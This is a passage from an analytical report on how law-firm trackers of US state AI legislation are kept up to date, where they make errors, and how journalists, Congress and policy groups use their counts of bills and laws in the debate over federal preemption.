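Splitting a law into several rows makes a tracker harder to keep up to date. Orrick lists the California AI Transparency Act once under "AI Transparency" and once under "AI in Social Media & Online Platforms". The first row reflects two 2026 amendments. The second mentions only the 2025 amendment and omits online platforms' duty to let users inspect data about where content came from, although those platforms are the companies most likely to look under that label.

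Orrick's tracker lists Colorado's HB 1195, on AI in psychotherapy, twice under "AI Healthcare". One row covers licensed therapists, and the other covers anyone who presents an AI system as a therapist. Orrick puts the second kind of row under "User-Facing AI" for similar laws in Illinois, Maine and Rhode Island, so the label on Colorado's second row is probably a mistake. A chatbot company that filters by "User-Facing AI" would miss the law.

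Amendments can also leave a row with the wrong date. California's original law on companion chatbots took effect on 1 January 2026. Orrick has since added the child-safety audits required by a later law, SB 1119, to that law's row but kept the original date. Orrick's separate row for SB 1119 lists an effective date of 1 July 2027. An operator who read only the first row would think the audits were already required.

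The worst mistake reverses a law's meaning. In its October row for California's AB 1159, Orrick writes that the law "requires" operators of school websites and apps to use student information to train AI. A year earlier, when the bill was still pending, Steptoe summarised it as a ban on using student data that way, with an exception for educational purposes. Orrick almost certainly meant "prohibits", since such a requirement makes little sense in a student privacy law.

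## How do journalists and policymakers use the trackers?

Journalists and policymakers seem to cite the law-firm trackers only occasionally. The clearest example is an article from early 2024 based on BCLP's map. Writers more often get figures from MultiState or the National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL). Hearing testimony and agency filings may contain more examples. Citations don't measure how many people consult the trackers, since someone who finds a law through a tracker may cite only the law.

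### An article built on BCLP's map

Legal Dive, a news site for corporate lawyers, used BCLP's tracker to report that roughly a third of states had at least one AI law, and that most of these laws were meant to curb profiling. Another third were considering their first, so about 30 states might soon have one.

The article is undated but almost certainly from early 2024. It says Colorado's privacy law took effect "last year", which was 2023, and does not mention the Colorado AI Act of May 2024. It also discusses failed bills, which BCLP had added to its tracker by 12 February 2024.

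The finding about profiling results largely from BCLP's choice of laws. Legal Dive names twelve states whose comprehensive privacy laws have a clause on profiling. Only two of them, California and Colorado, had another AI law, so the other ten counted only because of their privacy laws. Without those laws, the total would fall from about 17 states to about seven. Orrick said in September 2024 that it excluded comprehensive privacy laws, so a reporter using its tracker that year could have reached a quite different conclusion.

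Legal Dive explains that many of the provisions are in privacy laws. But it describes profiling as a use of AI, although profiling clauses can also apply to software without AI. It also says California's privacy law lets people opt out of profiling. The law left this to a state agency, whose rules give people that right only from 1 January 2027. The article credits BCLP's summary for the details of the opt-out, so the mistake may have come from the tracker.

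Legal Dive took the count and summaries of individual laws from BCLP. It also quoted the tracker's introduction, which warns of an "uncertain regulatory environment that must be closely monitored". BCLP sells help with that monitoring, so the article repeated part of the firm's sales pitch.

### Other routes into the press

In March 2026 S&P Global reported that states had enacted 145 AI-related laws in 2025, "a more than 50% increase" over the year before, and credited MultiState. But MultiState's count for 2024 was 99, which makes the increase 46 per cent.

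Law firms also publish their own counts. Loeb & Loeb's *States Forging Ahead with New AI Laws Despite Federal Opposition*, from March 2026, says that 44 states had at least one AI law "at last count". The firm does not explain how it counted, but it directs readers to its own tracker. Legal Dive's figure two years earlier was a third of states, which suggests very rapid growth, but some of the difference may come from different definitions of an AI law. Loeb & Loeb also says Colorado enacted its AI Act "last year", in 2025, but the governor signed it in 2024.

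Some lawyers write directly for policy readers. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), all of the law firm DLA Piper, summarised that year's California bills in *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* for the website Tech Policy Press. The article appeared on 15 September, while the governor was still deciding on many of the bills. One was SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", which would bar employers from disciplining or dismissing workers based solely on an automated system's output, and would require a person to corroborate the result if an employer relied mainly on such a system. According to Tobey and colleagues, no other state has such a ban. SB 947 was not yet law, so it would not have appeared in Orrick's table.

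At least one specialist outlet, The Fashion Law, keeps its own list, *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*. An entry on a proposal to protect visual artists from AI imitations of their style explains what the proposal could mean for designers and illustrators.

### Congress and the Commerce Department

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a Congressional Research Service (CRS) report for members of Congress, takes its count of state bills from NCSL. By late April 2025, NCSL had found more than 1,000 bills containing the term "AI" in at least 48 states and Puerto Rico. CRS notes that these ranged from rules on disclosing AI-generated content to commemorative resolutions.

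The CRS report cites White & Case's *AI Watch* in only one of its 170 notes, on China. It also cites other law firms on China, Britain and the European Union. For American state laws, it mostly links to the legislatures' own websites. That makes sense, because an American researcher can easily read a California statute but may need help with Chinese regulations.

The Commerce Department might also have had reason to use a tracker, because the December 2025 executive order required it to publish an evaluation of state AI laws with a list of "onerous" ones.

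The department missed its deadline of 11 March 2026 for publishing the list, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-market legal group. The Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, expected the list to include Colorado's AI Act. Colorado replaced that law on 14 May, so a list published on time would probably have needed correcting within about nine weeks. It is unclear whether the department has used any law firm's tracker.

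### The argument over 1,200 bills

Think tanks and advocacy groups also use law firms' work, though not always their trackers. In an April 2026 brief, the centrist policy group Center Forward (2026) cites a Jackson Walker article on Texas's AI laws and a Perkins Coie article on California's.

Supporters of preemption have used the number of state bills as an argument since at least 2025. A report by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025) cites a Lawfare article titled "1,000 AI Bills: Time for Congress to Get Serious About Preemption". In 2026 the White House adviser David Sacks also cited some 1,200 AI-related bills introduced that year as evidence that states were "going in fifty different directions".

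Hayden (2026) quotes and disputes these remarks in *Patchwork or Consensus?*, a memo for the Institute for Family Studies, a think tank that studies marriage and family life. He does not say where Sacks got his number. MultiState's final count for 2025 was 1,208, and its count for 2026 had reached 1,561 by March, so Sacks may have been quoting the 2025 total.

Hayden replies with MultiState's figures from November 2025, when states had enacted 136 of the 1,136 bills introduced that year. He adds that only 26 of the new laws "directly regulated AI companies". He also analyses 276 laws enacted from 2023 to 2025, using data from NCSL and MultiState, neither of which is a law firm. Of these laws, 33 from only 12 states placed specific duties on developers or deployers (organisations that use AI in their work).

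The numbers support Hayden's main point that most bills fail and that most AI laws impose no specific duties on private companies. But he misdescribes the 26 laws, and even fewer of them are aimed at companies that build AI than he says. MultiState classifies 16 as laws on deployers, including a food delivery law and one on facial recognition in schools. Only ten are in its two groups for developers, and some of those also bind deployers.

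The figure of 26 also leaves out some duties on private companies. Texas's SB 441 requires AI apps and websites that host deepfakes to remove sexual ones within 72 hours of a reasonable request. MultiState mentions the law when discussing deepfakes but does not count it among the 26. Another analyst might reach a somewhat higher total, because the line between punishing misuse and regulating a business is hard to draw.

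A broad definition of an AI law helps both Sacks and Hayden. It gives Sacks a large number of bills, and it makes the 33 laws with specific duties look like a small share of Hayden's 276. That total includes 43 laws on budgets, some of which fund things like wildfire forecasting. Leaving out all 43 would raise the share from 12 to about 14 per cent, so Hayden's conclusion would still hold.

Whether state laws form a patchwork depends on how much they differ for a company operating in several states, which neither the number of bills nor the share that pass can show. A company may find it easier to follow 33 similar laws than three that conflict. Hayden argues that states share the same concerns, but in his own examples they act on them differently. California, New Hampshire and Texas all protect children from harmful chatbots. Texas also requires age checks on websites that offer tools for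 making sexual material harmful to minors, while the California and New Hampshire chatbot laws do not require companies to verify users' ages.

Hayden's April memo says New York's RAISE Act bans releasing AI models that pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Orrick's tracker lists no such ban in its row on the amended act, so it could have helped him with this detail.

### Why the debate uses bill counts

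Orrick's *AI Law Center* (2026), the April edition of the firm's bulletin, puts the number of enacted laws at "200+", a count that might have seemed more relevant. The published figures vary widely because they measure different things.

| Figure | What it counts | Who gives it |
|---|---|---|
| 1,200 | Bills introduced in 2026 | Sacks, quoted by Hayden |
| 1,136 | Bills introduced in 2025, as of November | MultiState |
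| 276 | Laws enacted from 2023 to 2025, including budgets | Hayden |
| 200+ | Laws in the tracker, whatever their year | Orrick, April 2026 |
| 136 | Laws enacted in 2025, as of November | MultiState |
| 33 | Laws from 2023 to 2025 with specific duties on developers or deployers | Hayden |
| 26 | Laws from 2025 with specific duties on private developers or deployers | MultiState |

Bill counts suit supporters of preemption partly because the counts are large and available early. Legislators introduce many bills at the start of the year, months before any could appear in Orrick's table.

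Counting bills is also reasonable. Congress needs to know what states are considering, since preemption would restrict future laws as well as existing ones. Companies also spend money following and lobbying on bills that never pass. But a raw total is a poor measure of that burden, since it can include several versions of the same proposal and bills that create study groups.

Orrick's total would not settle the argument either, because it is rounded, covers laws from many years, and does not separate duties on AI companies from criminal laws on sexual images. BCLP does track bills, but readers would have to add up its entries state by state to get a national total.

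The law firms wrote their trackers for companies that need to know their duties. MultiState had the political debate in mind and published totals that a politician or reporter could quote straight away. Its paper *An Analysis of 2025 State AI Laws & Federal Preemption* opens with House leaders' plan to put preemption into the annual defence bill.
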